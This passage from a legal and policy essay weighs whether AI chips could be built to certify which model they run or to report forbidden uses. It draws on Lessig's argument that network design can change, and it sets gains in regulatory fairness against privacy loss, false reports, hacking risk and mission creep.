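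It is unsettled how far the O'Brien test applies to training an AI model, because courts would first have to decide whether training is expression. According to a16z, the First Amendment probably protects what AI models write. If so, a rule against particular outputs would be harder to defend in court than one based only on the number of operations. A duty to publish a safety plan raises a separate question, because it requires a company to speak.

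### Lessig's warning that networks can change

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that uses may be invisible only because of the current design. This section has so far assumed that the law has to accept that invisibility.

The internet's basic protocols carried packets of data from one address to another without establishing who had sent them or what they were about. In the 1990s many people believed that governments could therefore never regulate it. Lessig agreed that this design made regulation difficult, but pointed out that engineers had chosen it and could choose another. He compared the University of Chicago, where anyone could plug a computer into a socket on campus and use the internet anonymously, with Harvard, where people first had to register their computers and the university could trace what each one did. Both networks used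 the same basic protocols, but Harvard had added a layer that identified users.

Lessig expected businesses to add layers that identify users because they wanted to know their customers, and governments to encourage this because identified users are easier to regulate. A law can regulate users indirectly by changing the technology they depend on. For example, a 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police can tap calls with legal permission.

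Power readings from today's chips can't distinguish a school's lessons from a fraudster's e-mails, but a future chip could keep a signed record of the model it runs or send the model's outputs to another program for inspection. People who defend the privacy of computing by saying that chips can't reveal its content are therefore relying on a limitation that a manufacturer or a government could remove.

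### What would be gained and lost if chips reported their uses?

A chip that certified which model it was running would make some rules fairer. A weather centre could avoid duties meant for AI developers by proving that it was simulating storms. Training would be harder to hide, so a duty would prevent more harm for the same cost. An inspector could also check that a company was running the model it had tested and not a more dangerous one.

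The redesign would help much less with identifying purposes. It would expose everyone's text but would not reliably reveal fraud, because a fraudster's e-mails look like a bank's.

Lessig imagines a more discreet search, in which a program spreads from computer to computer looking for illegal copies of one secret government document, does no damage, and reports back only if it finds one. Innocent people would never notice it. If protection against searches exists only to spare people disruption, they have lost nothing. But if it also exists because the state shouldn't search people it has no reason to suspect, the program wrongs everyone it searches. Lessig thinks the American constitution doesn't settle whether the protection has this second purpose, because in the eighteenth century every search was disruptive.

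A chip that reported only forbidden uses would raise the same question, and it would also make mistakes. Lessig's program looks for a known document, but the chip would have to determine whether an unfamiliar text was part of a crime. If chips inspected a billion requests a day and wrongly reported one in 1,000, they would produce a million false reports daily.

Such a system would also attract people who wanted the information for themselves. In November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. Among other things, the hackers had copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders. A reporting system inside every AI chip would be an even more valuable target.

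How much would be lost depends on which chips had to report. Yo Shavit, a researcher who has proposed monitoring AI chips, wrote in a passage quoted by Howard that policing citizens' personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that the rules wouldn't work without such policing, because people can connect personal computers to train large models. But a rule can be worthwhile without catching everyone. A rule that applied only to large data centres, and required chips to certify only the model and the number of operations, would provide most of the gains without exposing customers' text.

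Even that limit might not last. Once chips have a protected part that reports to the authorities, a later government could order a software update that makes it report more, and the chips' owners might be unable to refuse.
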